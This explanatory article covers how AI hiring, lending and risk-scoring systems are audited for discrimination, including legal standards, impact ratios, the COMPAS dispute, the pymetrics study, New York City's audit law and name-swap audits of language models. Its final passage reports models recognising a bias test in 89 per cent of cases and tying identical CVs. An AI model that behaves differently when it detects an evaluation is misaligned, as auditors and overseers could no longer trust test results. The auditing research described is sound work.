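# Auditing AI systems for discrimination: causal analysis, gaps in training data and mandated access for outside testers

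## What is an audit for discrimination, and who carries it out?

Employers, banks, landlords and advertising platforms use AI systems to rank job applicants, price loans, screen tenants and choose who sees an advertisement. An audit for discrimination is a structured test of whether such a system meets a stated standard of equal treatment for groups of people. The auditor sends the system test cases, or collects decisions from its ordinary use, and compares the results for different groups, such as men and women or people of different ethnic origins.

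Some researchers define an audit more narrowly. Scheffler (2026), in *Opening AI’s black box*, quotes the computer scientist Danaé Metaxa, who describes an audit as probing a system "without direct access to the internals of that system". That would exclude a company's tests of its own code. Bandy (2021), in *Problematic Machine Behavior*, reviewed the research literature and counted only empirical studies of systems in public use, leaving out simulations of imaginary systems and interviews about how people feel about an algorithm. Of the 62 studies included, 21 dealt mainly with discrimination and 29 with distortion, such as search results that skew what people see. Companies and lawmakers also use "audit" for internal work. This wider definition is more useful because internal and external auditors try to answer the same question about a system and differ mostly in how much of it they can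 see.

An auditor must first choose a standard for discrimination. A hiring tool can invite men and women to interview at equal rates and still reject qualified women more often than qualified men. That tool would pass a test of equal invitation rates but fail a test of equal rejection rates among qualified applicants.

### Who audits

A company's internal audit team sees more of an AI system than other auditors do. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) describes such teams as having "white-box" access, which means they can examine the model's internals, the data and the development process. But they work for the managers who want the product released, and the company decides whether anyone else reads the findings.

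A contracted auditor is an outside firm that the company hires. It usually has partial ("grey-box") access, which lets it read documentation and run tests under conditions the company controls. Because the company pays for the audit and normally has a say in its scope, a technically sound audit can still leave out the product that most needed testing.

Independent auditors choose their own questions. Outside testers are researchers, journalists, civil society groups and public agencies that test a system they neither built nor run. Most have only black-box access, which means they can send inputs and see outputs. Regulators often have more access because the law can entitle them to documents and logs. The people freest to publish a bad result usually have the least access. Ordinary users also report failures that no controlled test had produced, which is one reason Vadlamani and colleagues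 conclude that no single kind of auditor has a complete view.

Many employers buy their hiring software from vendors and are legally responsible for a system they cannot inspect. In *Our Tech, Our Future*, Akinwumi, Burrows and colleagues expect vendors to withhold most proprietary details. They advise employers to evaluate a tool on their own data and keep monitoring its effects after deployment.

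### What counts as discrimination

Discrimination law distinguishes between disparate treatment and disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating a person worse because of a legally protected attribute such as race, sex, age or disability. For example, an employer might throw away applications from women. Disparate impact means that a neutral rule disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification.

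The leading American case on disparate impact is *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Duke Power required workers to have a high school diploma or a passing score on an intelligence test. Neither requirement was significantly related to job performance, and both disproportionately excluded Black workers. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court ruled against the company because Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law on job discrimination, also covers practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation".

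Congress wrote the idea into the statute in 1991. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion otherwise hostile to the doctrine, sets out how a claim now runs:

1. The worker shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity.
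3. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that the employer refuses an equally effective practice with a smaller impact.

European law has near counterparts to disparate treatment and disparate impact, called direct and indirect discrimination. Under the EU's Racial Equality Directive of 2000, a neutral rule that puts people of one ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Unlike direct discrimination claims in Europe, disparate treatment claims in the United States generally require proof of intent.

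To put a number on a gap, auditors often start with the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of one group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

Suppose 200 men and 150 women apply for a job, and a screening tool passes 80 of the men and 45 of the women. The selection rates are 40 per cent and 30 per cent, so the impact ratio for women is 0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 0.75. Under the four-fifths rule in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four US federal agencies adopted in 1978, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign. EU law has no fixed threshold, and courts there judge the size of a disadvantage case by case. The ratio alone does not decide a case in either system, since a gap of this size could come from the tool, the mix of applicants or chance.

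### Discrimination without the protected attribute

A developer builds a model from training data, the examples that the model is meant to imitate or generalise from. For a hiring tool, these might be ten years of applications, each marked with whether the firm hired the applicant. Training adjusts the numbers inside the model until its outputs come close to the recorded decisions. If the firm's recruiters favoured men, a model that closely matches their decisions will favour men too.

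Deleting the column for sex does not fix this, because other columns contain much of the same information. A feature such as a postcode or a name is called a proxy when it carries information about a protected attribute. Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon had abandoned an experimental recruiting tool that marked down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", which meant it could penalise women without a record of applicants' sex.

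Suppose a lender's model uses postcodes but never receives anyone's ethnicity. Two districts send 100 applicants each. In the first, 80 belong to an ethnic minority; in the second, 20 do. The model approves 30 per cent of each group in the first district and 60 per cent of each group in the second. Of the 100 minority applicants, 24 + 12 = 36 get a loan. Of the 100 others, 6 + 48 = 54 do. The impact ratio is 36/54, or 0.67, even though both groups have the same approval rate within each district. Whether the lender has broken the law depends on how good its reasons are for using postcodes.

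Discrimination by proxy is older than software. A Bulgarian electricity company hung its meters at least six metres up in a mostly Roma district and at eye level elsewhere. In the 2015 *CHEZ* case, the EU's Court of Justice held that this could be direct discrimination if the company had acted for reasons connected with ethnic origin, and might be indirect discrimination if it had not.

Biased records are only one source of trouble. In the Justice Department's *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights, Fair Competition, Consumer Protection* (2024), a group of federal agencies also warned of datasets that represent the population poorly and of developers who make wrong assumptions about the people who will use their systems. A model trained on few examples of a group may be less accurate for members of that group.

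### From paired testers to sock puppets

The basic method predates AI by decades. American fair housing groups sent out pairs of testers, one Black and one white, with matching incomes and families, to ask the same landlord about the same flat. One visit proves little, but if over many visits the landlord keeps telling the white tester, but not the Black tester, about vacancies, race is the most likely explanation. In *Havens Realty Corp. v. Coleman* (1982), the Supreme Court allowed a Black tester to sue over false information about vacancies, even though she never intended to rent.

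Economists adapted the method to the job market, using written applications instead of actors. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan (2004) sent about 5,000 fictitious CVs to employers in Boston and Chicago and assigned the names at random. CVs with white-sounding names drew about 50 per cent more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. Random assignment controlled for other differences between applicants better than careful matching of testers had, because two actors always differ in something besides race.

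In 2014 Christian Sandvig and colleagues proposed auditing internet platforms in the same spirit. Their types of audit include these:

- In a code audit, researchers obtain the program and read it.
- In a scraping audit, they query the platform systematically and record what comes back.
- In a sock puppet audit, they write programs that pose as users and compare what each "user" receives.
- In a crowdsourced audit, they recruit real people to do the testing.

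The sock puppet audit descends most directly from paired testing. Bandy also lists a "carrier puppet", a fake user whose actions affect real users. Bandy found that code audits were rare, even though more and more influential algorithms had become open source.

Scraping can mean reading web pages, but it is often done through an API (application programming interface), which lets a program send queries to a system or request data from it. A program with API access can submit thousands of versions of a CV overnight, identical except for the name, and store every score, while a person using a chat window has to type one question at a time. Companies mostly decide who gets API access and on what terms, though the EU's Digital Services Act now requires the largest platforms to share some data with approved researchers.

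### The law in late 2026

In the United States, the statutory ban on disparate impact in employment is unchanged, but the federal government has been abandoning its enforcement. President Trump set this policy in April 2025 with Executive Order 14281. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules under Title VI, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers recipients of federal money. The Transportation Department followed in June 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026), and the Education Department in July, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). These withdrawals matter because the Supreme Court held in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that private individuals cannot sue to enforce Title VI rules on disparate impact, so nobody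 can take over under that statute when an agency stops enforcing them.

The law on credit and housing is less settled. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* describes how the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau deleted the "effects test", another name for disparate impact, from its equal credit rules with effect from 21 July 2026. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* leaves open whether courts will accept the bureau's reading of the statute. The housing department, HUD (2026), proposed in January to drop its own disparate impact rules. *What HUD's Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice* (Lehman, 2026) explains that courts would then have to decide such claims without a test from the agency. They could still rely on the Supreme Court's 2015 *Inclusive Communities* decision,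 which recognised disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act.

For employment, the most important development was the Office of Legal Counsel's opinion of 9 June 2026, which the Justice Department presented as carrying out the executive order. The Office of Legal Counsel argued that liability for unequal results alone pushes employers to hire by race to avoid lawsuits. Its example was New Haven, where the fire department discarded a promotion exam after white firefighters outscored the rest. It reads Title VII as treating selection procedures as job-related unless they are irrational or arbitrary, and as requiring a plaintiff to prove that the specific practice caused the gap and that an equally effective alternative would cause a smaller one. Former agency leaders objected that the argument relies on a concurrence by Justice Scalia that no other justice joined, according to Husch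 Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*. They have a point, because the 1991 statute puts the burden of proving business necessity on the employer, and an executive-branch opinion cannot change that. The opinion also does not end private or state-law claims, as National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) makes clear.

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, plans to rescind its interpretive part of the Uniform Guidelines, which contain the four-fifths rule. National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026) lists November 2026 as the projected date for final action, which would take effect in January 2027. The draft has gone to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. In July the EEOC (2026) also proposed ending the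 reports in which larger employers break down their workforce by sex, race and national origin, which would deprive investigators of a regular source of data.

Private plaintiffs and the states carry out the remaining enforcement. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge in California ruled in May 2025 that job applicants aged 40 and over could join a collective claim about the company's screening software. A growing number of states and cities apply their own disparate impact standards or, like New York City, require bias audits of automated hiring tools. In September 2026, fourteen state attorneys general announced that they would keep enforcing civil rights protections in housing, lending, employment, education and healthcare, and the National Fair Housing Alliance, or NFHA (2026), welcomed the announcement. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*,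 Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, regards traditional civil rights law as one of the few tools available until Congress legislates on AI. But plaintiffs without a federal investigator have to find evidence elsewhere, which makes the work of outside testers more valuable than before.

EU law still prohibits both direct and indirect discrimination, and its directives apply to decisions made by software as they do to those made by people. Once a claimant presents facts from which a court may presume discrimination, the defendant must disprove it. EU rules on race extend to housing and other services, while those on age, disability, religion and sexual orientation cover only employment, although many member states go further. Data protection law adds a qualified right not to be subject to purely automated decisions with serious effects. The Court of Justice ruled in December 2023 that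 a credit agency's score can itself be such a decision if the lender relies on it heavily. The AI Act of 2024 classes hiring and credit scoring systems as high-risk and requires their providers to examine training data for bias. Those duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to delay them until as late as December 2027.

Auditors on both sides of the Atlantic face three questions: whether there is a disparity between groups, what causes it, and how much access to the system and its data they need to find out. The cause may be the protected attribute itself, a proxy for it, a gap in the training data, or a difference between applicants that the system had good reason to consider.

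## How do auditors measure unequal outcomes?

Researchers who send out altered CVs have to invent test cases, but an auditor who can obtain a system's past decisions can study those instead. The auditor must first choose which decision to study. Hiring involves several, such as the software's recommendation, the recruiter's invitation and the job offer, and a gap between groups at one stage can shrink or grow at the next. The auditor must then choose which groups to compare and the unit of analysis, which could be one job, all the jobs a single employer advertises, or every customer of a software vendor.

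The auditor then works out each group's selection rate, the share that receives the favourable decision, and the impact ratio. Ruling out chance takes more work. For selection rates s₁ and s₂ in groups of n₁ and n₂ people, the usual test is:

z = (s₁ − s₂) ÷ √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p is the selection rate of the two groups combined. If a tool had the same underlying selection rate for both groups, z would be above 1.96 or below −1.96 about 5 per cent of the time.

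The screening tool that passed 80 of 200 men and 45 of 150 women has an impact ratio of 0.75, which is a warning sign under the four-fifths rule, but its z of 1.93 is just short of the 1.96 cut-off. With twice as many applicants and the same selection rates, z would be 2.73. In very large samples, even a small difference can exceed the cut-off. Selection rates of 50 and 49 per cent in groups of 50,000 give a z of about 3.2, although the impact ratio is 0.98. Auditors therefore often look for both a ratio below 0.8 and a z of at least 1.96.

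It is possible to work out in advance how many records an audit needs. Suppose the auditor wants an 80 per cent chance (the "power" of the test) of detecting a real difference between selection rates of 40 and 50 per cent. An approximate formula is:

n per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.5) ÷ (0.5 − 0.4)² ≈ 385

The 0.84 corresponds to 80 per cent power. A slightly more exact calculation gives 388, so the auditor should plan for about 390 people in each group. Detecting a gap half as wide takes roughly four times as many. *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (2023) recommends treating these numbers as rough approximations and points out that few researchers had paid attention to the statistics of fairness audits.

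Some groups are too small for any gap to count as evidence. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates this limit for groups of different sizes. If a tool rejects half of all applicants, it will reject everyone in a group of four about 6 per cent of the time by chance, so an auditor who sees this result cannot rule out chance at the 5 per cent level.

### COMPAS and the conflict between measures

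Unlike selection rates, false positive and false negative rates take into account whether a tool's predictions were correct. Among people who did not go on to do what the tool predicts, the false positive rate is the share it wrongly flagged. Among people who did, the false negative rate is the share it missed. A score is calibrated across groups if people with the same score are equally likely to have the predicted outcome, regardless of group. A dispute that began in 2016 showed that a tool can pass one of these plausible tests of fairness and fail another.

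The dispute concerned COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how the news organisation ProPublica obtained scores from Broward County, Florida, through a public records request and matched them with arrests over the following two years. ProPublica counted every score of 5 or more as "higher risk".

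| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend but scored higher risk (false positive rate) | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| Reoffended but scored low risk (false negative rate) | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| Reoffended, among those scored higher risk | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

ProPublica concluded from the first two rows that the tool was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe, the developer, pointed to figures like those in the third row, where a higher-risk score meant about the same chance of reoffending for either group. This property is called predictive parity. Other critics of ProPublica found that the scores were also calibrated. Vadlamani and colleagues give an example in which one auditing tool confirms both sides' claims.

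Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, explained how both could be right. Let p be the base rate, meaning the share of a group that reoffends. Let PPV be the share of flagged people who reoffend, FPR the false positive rate and FNR the false negative rate. Then for any group:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

In the Broward data the base rate was 51 per cent for Black defendants and 39 per cent for white defendants. If a tool had a PPV of 60 per cent and a false negative rate of 35 per cent in both groups, the equation would give a false positive rate of 45 per cent for Black defendants and 28 per cent for white defendants. As long as base rates differ and predictions are imperfect, a developer who equalises PPV will have unequal false positive rates, unequal false negative rates, or both. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*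 (2016) examines a related conflict using average scores, so moving the line between low and high risk does not resolve it.

The right measure depends on how a court uses the score. A judge deciding how far to trust a "high risk" label needs the PPV. If a high score leads to a harsher penalty, the false positive rate measures how often people who would not have reoffended are exposed to that penalty by mistake. In Broward County, this rate was higher for Black defendants. The base rates are also open to question because ProPublica counted new arrests. If police arrested Black residents more readily for the same conduct, part of the 12-point difference would reflect policing.

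ProPublica also made a mistake in assembling its data. According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), the mistake inflated the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2 to 45.1 per cent. The mistake had little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds.

Employers do not learn how the people they turned away would have performed, so auditors of hiring software cannot count the good applicants a tool rejected. Most hiring audits rely on selection rates instead.

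### One vendor, 156 employers

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analyses 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. The vendor pymetrics screened all the applications. Applicants play online games meant to measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each customer, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish at least 50 of the employer's current staff in that role from random people in its database. The model then gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1. The researchers counted scores below 0.5 as "do not recommend", which on average covered 41.8 per cent of applications. They treated that result as a rejection because a typical position drew about 2,400 applications, too many for anyone to read.

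Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3 per cent of white applicants, 56.8 per cent of Hispanic applicants, 53.3 per cent of Asian applicants and 52.5 per cent of Black applicants. The pooled impact ratio for Black applicants is therefore about 0.90, well above 0.8. Researchers at pymetrics had earlier reported similarly reassuring results, also from pooled data.

Pooling results can hide a large disparity. Suppose a vendor screens 100 Black and 100 white applicants for warehouse jobs, and another 100 of each for finance jobs. For the warehouse jobs, 60 per cent of Black applicants and 40 per cent of white applicants pass. For the finance jobs, 20 per cent of Black applicants and 40 per cent of white applicants pass. Each group has 80 passes out of 200, so the pooled impact ratio is 1. But the ratio for Black applicants to the finance jobs is 0.5, and the warehouse results don't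 help those who were rejected. Pooling can also produce a gap that doesn't appear within any single unit, as with the lender whose approval rates were equal within each district but unequal overall.

US guidance measures adverse impact job by job, so Bommasani and colleagues tested each position separately. They included only positions with at least 30 applicants who had stated their race, and flagged a position only if its impact ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant. Hundreds of tests at the 5 per cent level will produce many false alarms, so they also applied the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged positions to 5 per cent.

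| Group | Positions with adverse impact | Share of the group's applications sent to them | Share of the group's applicants who applied to at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 82 (10.6%) | 25.9% | 30.7% |
| Asian | 47 (5.3%) | 14.7% | 18.5% |
| Hispanic | 6 (0.8%) | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| White | 4 (0.5%) | 0.8% | 1.1% |

Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary by the research team, gives the 26 per cent as a share of Black applicants, but in the paper it is a share of applications. If the flagged positions had recommended everyone at the rate of the most selected group, another 11,513 applications from Black candidates and 29,320 from Asian candidates would have advanced. Without the correction for multiple tests, the number of positions with adverse impact on Black applicants rises from 82 to 136.

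The results also depended on how the researchers grouped applicants. Only 17 positions showed adverse impact on women as a whole, but 56 showed adverse impact on Black women, and those 56 received 44 per cent of all applications from Black women.

The results do not establish that anyone broke the law. Bommasani and colleagues could not tell how well the games predict job performance, or whether pymetrics could have built an equally useful model with a smaller gap. The researchers expect that they undercounted the problem because nearly 60 per cent of applicants had no recorded race. The applicants also came from many countries, so the American four-fifths rule serves partly as a benchmark. Still, the gaps appeared in real decisions even though pymetrics tries to remove bias from each model before use.

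The researchers also checked for what they call systemic rejection, in which the models keep rejecting the same people. If three positions each reject 40 per cent of applicants and the decisions are independent, 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 6.4 per cent of people who apply to all three will be rejected every time. In the pymetrics data, the observed rate was higher than independent decisions would produce, for every number of applications. About 10 per cent of those who applied to four positions got no recommendation, and neither did 4 per cent of those who applied to ten. The second figure is based on only 522 people, those who applied to exactly ten positions.

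One cause is that 42 models were used for positions at more than one company, but few people applied to two companies with the same model. A more common cause is probably that pymetrics stores an applicant's game results and reuses them for 330 days, so different models score the same data. For comparison, the researchers used an earlier experiment in which economists sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US firms, and rejections closely matched the independent baseline. However, the economists had designed the fictitious applicants to be equally appealing, which weakens the contrast. Real applicants differ in ability, so a weak candidate could be rejected everywhere even if every employer used its own test.

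To see whether people were just applying for the wrong jobs, Bommasani and colleagues ran 939 randomly chosen applicants through 495 of the models. Every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 of them. Nobody applies for every job, so the researchers also simulated applications only to positions linked, through shared applicants, to the ones each person had really applied for. People had to apply to 25 of these positions before their chance of being rejected by all of them fell below 0.1 per cent. If the decisions had been independent, 10 applications would have been enough.

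### When nobody recorded race or sex

Many companies hold no data on race, and US credit law restricts lenders from collecting it. Auditors then estimate it, most often with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines a person's surname and address with census tables:

P(race | surname, place) ∝ P(surname | race) × P(race | place)

Suppose 0.5 per cent of group A and 0.1 per cent of group B have a certain surname, and a neighbourhood is 20 per cent A and 80 per cent B. Multiplying each group's surname rate by its share of the neighbourhood gives 0.001 for A and 0.0008 for B, so a resident with that surname has a 56 per cent chance of belonging to group A. In a real example from *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S* (2024), a person named Diaz in postcode 90403 has an 81 per cent chance of being Hispanic and a 13 per cent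 chance of being white. Auditors can estimate sex from first names in a similar way, though names that men and women share cause problems.

The formula assumes that surname and address are unrelated among people of the same race. This assumption is less realistic for broad categories, because Indian and Korean Americans both count as "Asian" but have different surnames and tend to live in different places. The census also undercounts minorities, and its surname files leave out many of their rarer names, as *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024) notes. In tests on voter files from Florida and North Carolina, *ℓBISG* (2026) reports that adding first names lowered county-level error in most cases.

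Good guesses about individuals' race can still produce a bad estimate of a disparity. If ten Black and ten white loan applicants share a surname and a street, BISG might give each a 50 per cent chance of being Black. Suppose the lender approves four of the Black applicants and six of the white ones, a gap of 20 percentage points. The usual method counts every applicant as half Black and half white, so it estimates a 50 per cent approval rate for both groups and misses the gap.

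In *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed*, McCartan, Fisher and colleagues (2023) measured the error from inferring race, using North Carolina voters, who state their race when they register. The real gap between Black and white voters in Democratic registration was 54.6 percentage points, but the most popular BISG method gave an estimate of 24.1. Their correction, BIRDiE, raised the estimate to 48.5. It assumes that surnames are unrelated to the outcome among people of the same race and area with otherwise similar records. That would be a poor assumption when auditing an employer who reacts to names on CVs.

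Estimated race can also make disparities look larger than they are. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) cites two mortgage studies in which this happened, so an auditor cannot assume that the true disparity is at least as large as a BISG estimate. Keeping the probabilities is still better than assigning each person to the most likely group, which adds further error according to *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (2026).

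### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City passed Local Law 144 in 2021 and, as CIO Dive reported, set 5 July 2023 as the start of enforcement. Employers that use an automated tool to "substantially assist or replace" human judgement in hiring or promotion must commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. The auditor reports selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race and by combinations of the two. For tools that produce scores, the auditor instead reports the share of each group above the median score, even if the employer uses a different cut-off. The audit does not have to cover age or disability. Local Law 144 also sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without violating it, though the published ratio may be used as evidence in a Title VII claim.

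Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, searched for these summaries for well over a year and found 116 audits in 44 reports, covering about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500. The low number does not prove widespread lawbreaking, because employers decide for themselves whether the rules cover their tools. The rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or lets it overrule human judgement. When an employer publishes no audit, outsiders cannot tell whether it is breaking the law or has decided the law does not apply. Earlier researchers called this "null compliance".

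Among the audits that Gerchick and colleagues found, 53 per cent contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8. Missing data make the others hard to trust, since 83 per cent of audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. If x applicants did not state their sex, the selection rate for women could lie anywhere between these limits:

women selected ÷ (women + x) and (women selected + x) ÷ (women + x)

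If another 50 people of unknown sex had applied to the tool that passed 45 of 150 women, the pass rate for women could be anywhere from 22.5 to 47.5 per cent. With the men's rate held at 40 per cent, the ratio of the women's rate to the men's could be anywhere from 0.56 to 1.19. Using this method, Gerchick and colleagues found that 70 per cent of the reported ratios could be below 0.8 in the worst case, where all the people whose group is unknown belong to one group. The figure fell to 28 per cent when they assumed that these people resembled the other applicants.

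Under the rules, auditors largely decide how to access the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out. When an employer has too little historical data, its auditor may use test data, and Gerchick and colleagues found audits based on scores from a random number generator. An employer may also rely on data pooled from a vendor's other customers, even if little or none of it is the employer's own. Bommasani and colleagues object that the city's worked example appears to merge different positions and even different employers, which would hide disparities like those they found at pymetrics.

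In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review that called the city's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection examined 32 published bias audits and identified one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. The department relied on complaints to find violations, but 75 per cent of the staff's test calls to the city's 311 hotline never reached the department. It agreed to most of the recommendations, including better routing of complaints and, where appropriate, asking employers to demonstrate their tools. Each violation can cost an employer up to $1,500 a day.

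## How do testers find out what a system responds to?

A low impact ratio shows that a hiring tool passes women at a lower rate than men, but not whether the tool responds to an applicant's sex. An auditor who can submit inputs can test this by changing one feature of an input, holding everything else fixed and comparing the outputs. For example, the auditor could put a woman's name on one copy of a CV and a man's name on another. If the two scores differ by more than the scores for the same copy submitted twice, the tool is responding to the name.

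In Bertrand and Mullainathan's field experiment, random assignment spread strong and weak CVs evenly across the names, so only the name differed systematically. Software makes the experiment easier because an auditor can submit every CV under every name. An auditor who can't run that many queries still has to balance the CVs across the names. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) ran into this problem in *The Audit Decides the Verdict* when they repeated part of a hiring audit with reworded instructions. The smaller sample had paired Black names with weaker CVs, so those names appeared to score 0.32 points lower on a five-point scale. When the researchers compared names on the same CVs, the effect of the new wording shrank to 0.01 points.

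A well-run experiment supports the claim that changing the name on a CV causes a particular model, with particular instructions, to give a different answer. It does not explain why CVs differ between groups. Suppose a tool deducts points for career breaks but ignores names. Two CVs that differ only in the name will get the same score, so the experiment will find no effect. If more women than men have taken career breaks, the tool will still pass fewer women. Altered-input experiments are therefore good at detecting disparate treatment but can miss disparate impact. Researchers also dispute whether changing a name tests the effect of race at all.

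### Language models that read CVs

Some employers now screen CVs with large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. A language model generates text in reply to a written instruction, called a prompt, so an auditor can ask it whether to interview an applicant.

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026. They took about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs in the United States and invented pairs of applicants with the same education, work history, age and sex. One applicant in each pair had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White name, both from lists that economists had used in field experiments. Each model assessed 24,024 pairs, one applicant at a time, and answered "yes" or "no" to whether the applicant should get a phone interview.

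Only the pairs with two different answers reveal a preference. With GPT-3.5-turbo, the one model from 2023, the White applicant alone got a "yes" in 953 pairs and the Black applicant alone in 443. The gap in favour of White names was (953 − 443) ÷ 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points. McNemar's test checks whether chance could explain such a lopsided split:

χ² = (|953 − 443| − 1)² ÷ (953 + 443) ≈ 186

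If the model had no preference, χ² would exceed 3.84 only about 5 per cent of the time.

Of the 13 later models, four had no significant gap and nine favoured Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, although two of those nine results are not significant after correction for multiple tests. The pattern for sex was similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the twelve later models tested favoured women, by as much as 5.80 points. Gao and colleagues suspect that developers overcorrected when they trained newer models to behave better. That is plausible, but a single model from 2023 is weak evidence about a whole generation. They also point out that favouring Black or female applicants is unequal treatment.

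Other recent audits differ in the details they vary and the questions they ask. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) added information about real employers to the prompt. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked for salary estimates. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) left out names and varied the languages and hobbies on CVs written for jobs in Singapore. Vohra and Ravikiran asked models to rate, shortlist or rank applicants.

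| Audit | Models | Material | What varied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 14 | 24,024 pairs of profiles | Names | From 2.12 points in favour of White names to 3.01 in favour of Black names |
| Karvonen and Marks | 7 in the main tests | 111 real CVs, plus invented scenarios | Names, pronouns, colleges | Up to 12 points in favour of Black and female applicants |
| Keita and colleagues | 5 | 2,484 CVs in 12 versions each | Names, pronouns, memberships, descriptions | Salaries 0.98 to 2.82 per cent higher for male versions |
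| Tan and colleagues | 18 | 100 CVs in 41 versions each | Languages, activities, volunteering, hobbies | Chinese and Caucasian men favoured |
| Vohra and Ravikiran | 5 | 12 hiring profiles under 40 names | Names | No gap that survived correction |

### Why the audits disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from what the models were asked. A DeepSeek model favoured women by 2.12 points when Gao and colleagues asked whom to interview, but a DeepSeek model estimated higher salaries for men when Keita and colleagues asked about pay. The two teams also changed different things. Keita and colleagues gave the male versions words such as "decisive" and the female versions words such as "empathetic", because people often describe men and women that way. To separate the effect of these descriptions from that of the name, title and pronouns, they swapped the descriptions on 300 CVs. Where the name,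 title and pronouns had a detectable effect, they accounted for between a third and three-fifths of the salary gap, and the descriptions accounted for the rest.

Realistic details in the prompt can matter even more. Karvonen and Marks told every model not to discriminate, and in a plain prompt this kept the racial gap below about 2 points in the four open models they tested. They then added the name, location and published description of the culture of a real company, such as Meta. Mistral Small's gap rose from 2 to 11 points in favour of Black applicants, and GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Asking the models to reason before answering removed these gaps, but an instruction to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates brought them back. Deleting the diversity language taken from Meta's careers page, which the researchers suspected was the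 cause, made little difference.

Vohra and Ravikiran tested newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, and found no such gaps. But they used short, plain prompts, and Karvonen and Marks had also found little bias with prompts like these. An employer's real prompt probably contains a job description, company values and a limit on how many candidates to accept, so finding no gaps with a plain prompt is weak evidence that the model will be unbiased in real use.

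A model may also recognise the test. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked models to rank four identical CVs with different names, the models tied all four every time. When asked afterwards what the request was for, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias in 89 per cent of cases. They also tied CVs that differed only in a hobby, so the ties do not prove that the models were hiding a racial preference. To disguise the test, the researchers mixed CVs of different quality and balanced them across the names. The models then mentioned bias only 2 per cent of the time, and the results ruled out a racial penalty in hiring larger than about 0.05 places in the ranking. Being listed first improved a CV's rank by 0.11 places, about twice the largest demographic effect, although the difference between the two effects was not statistically reliable.

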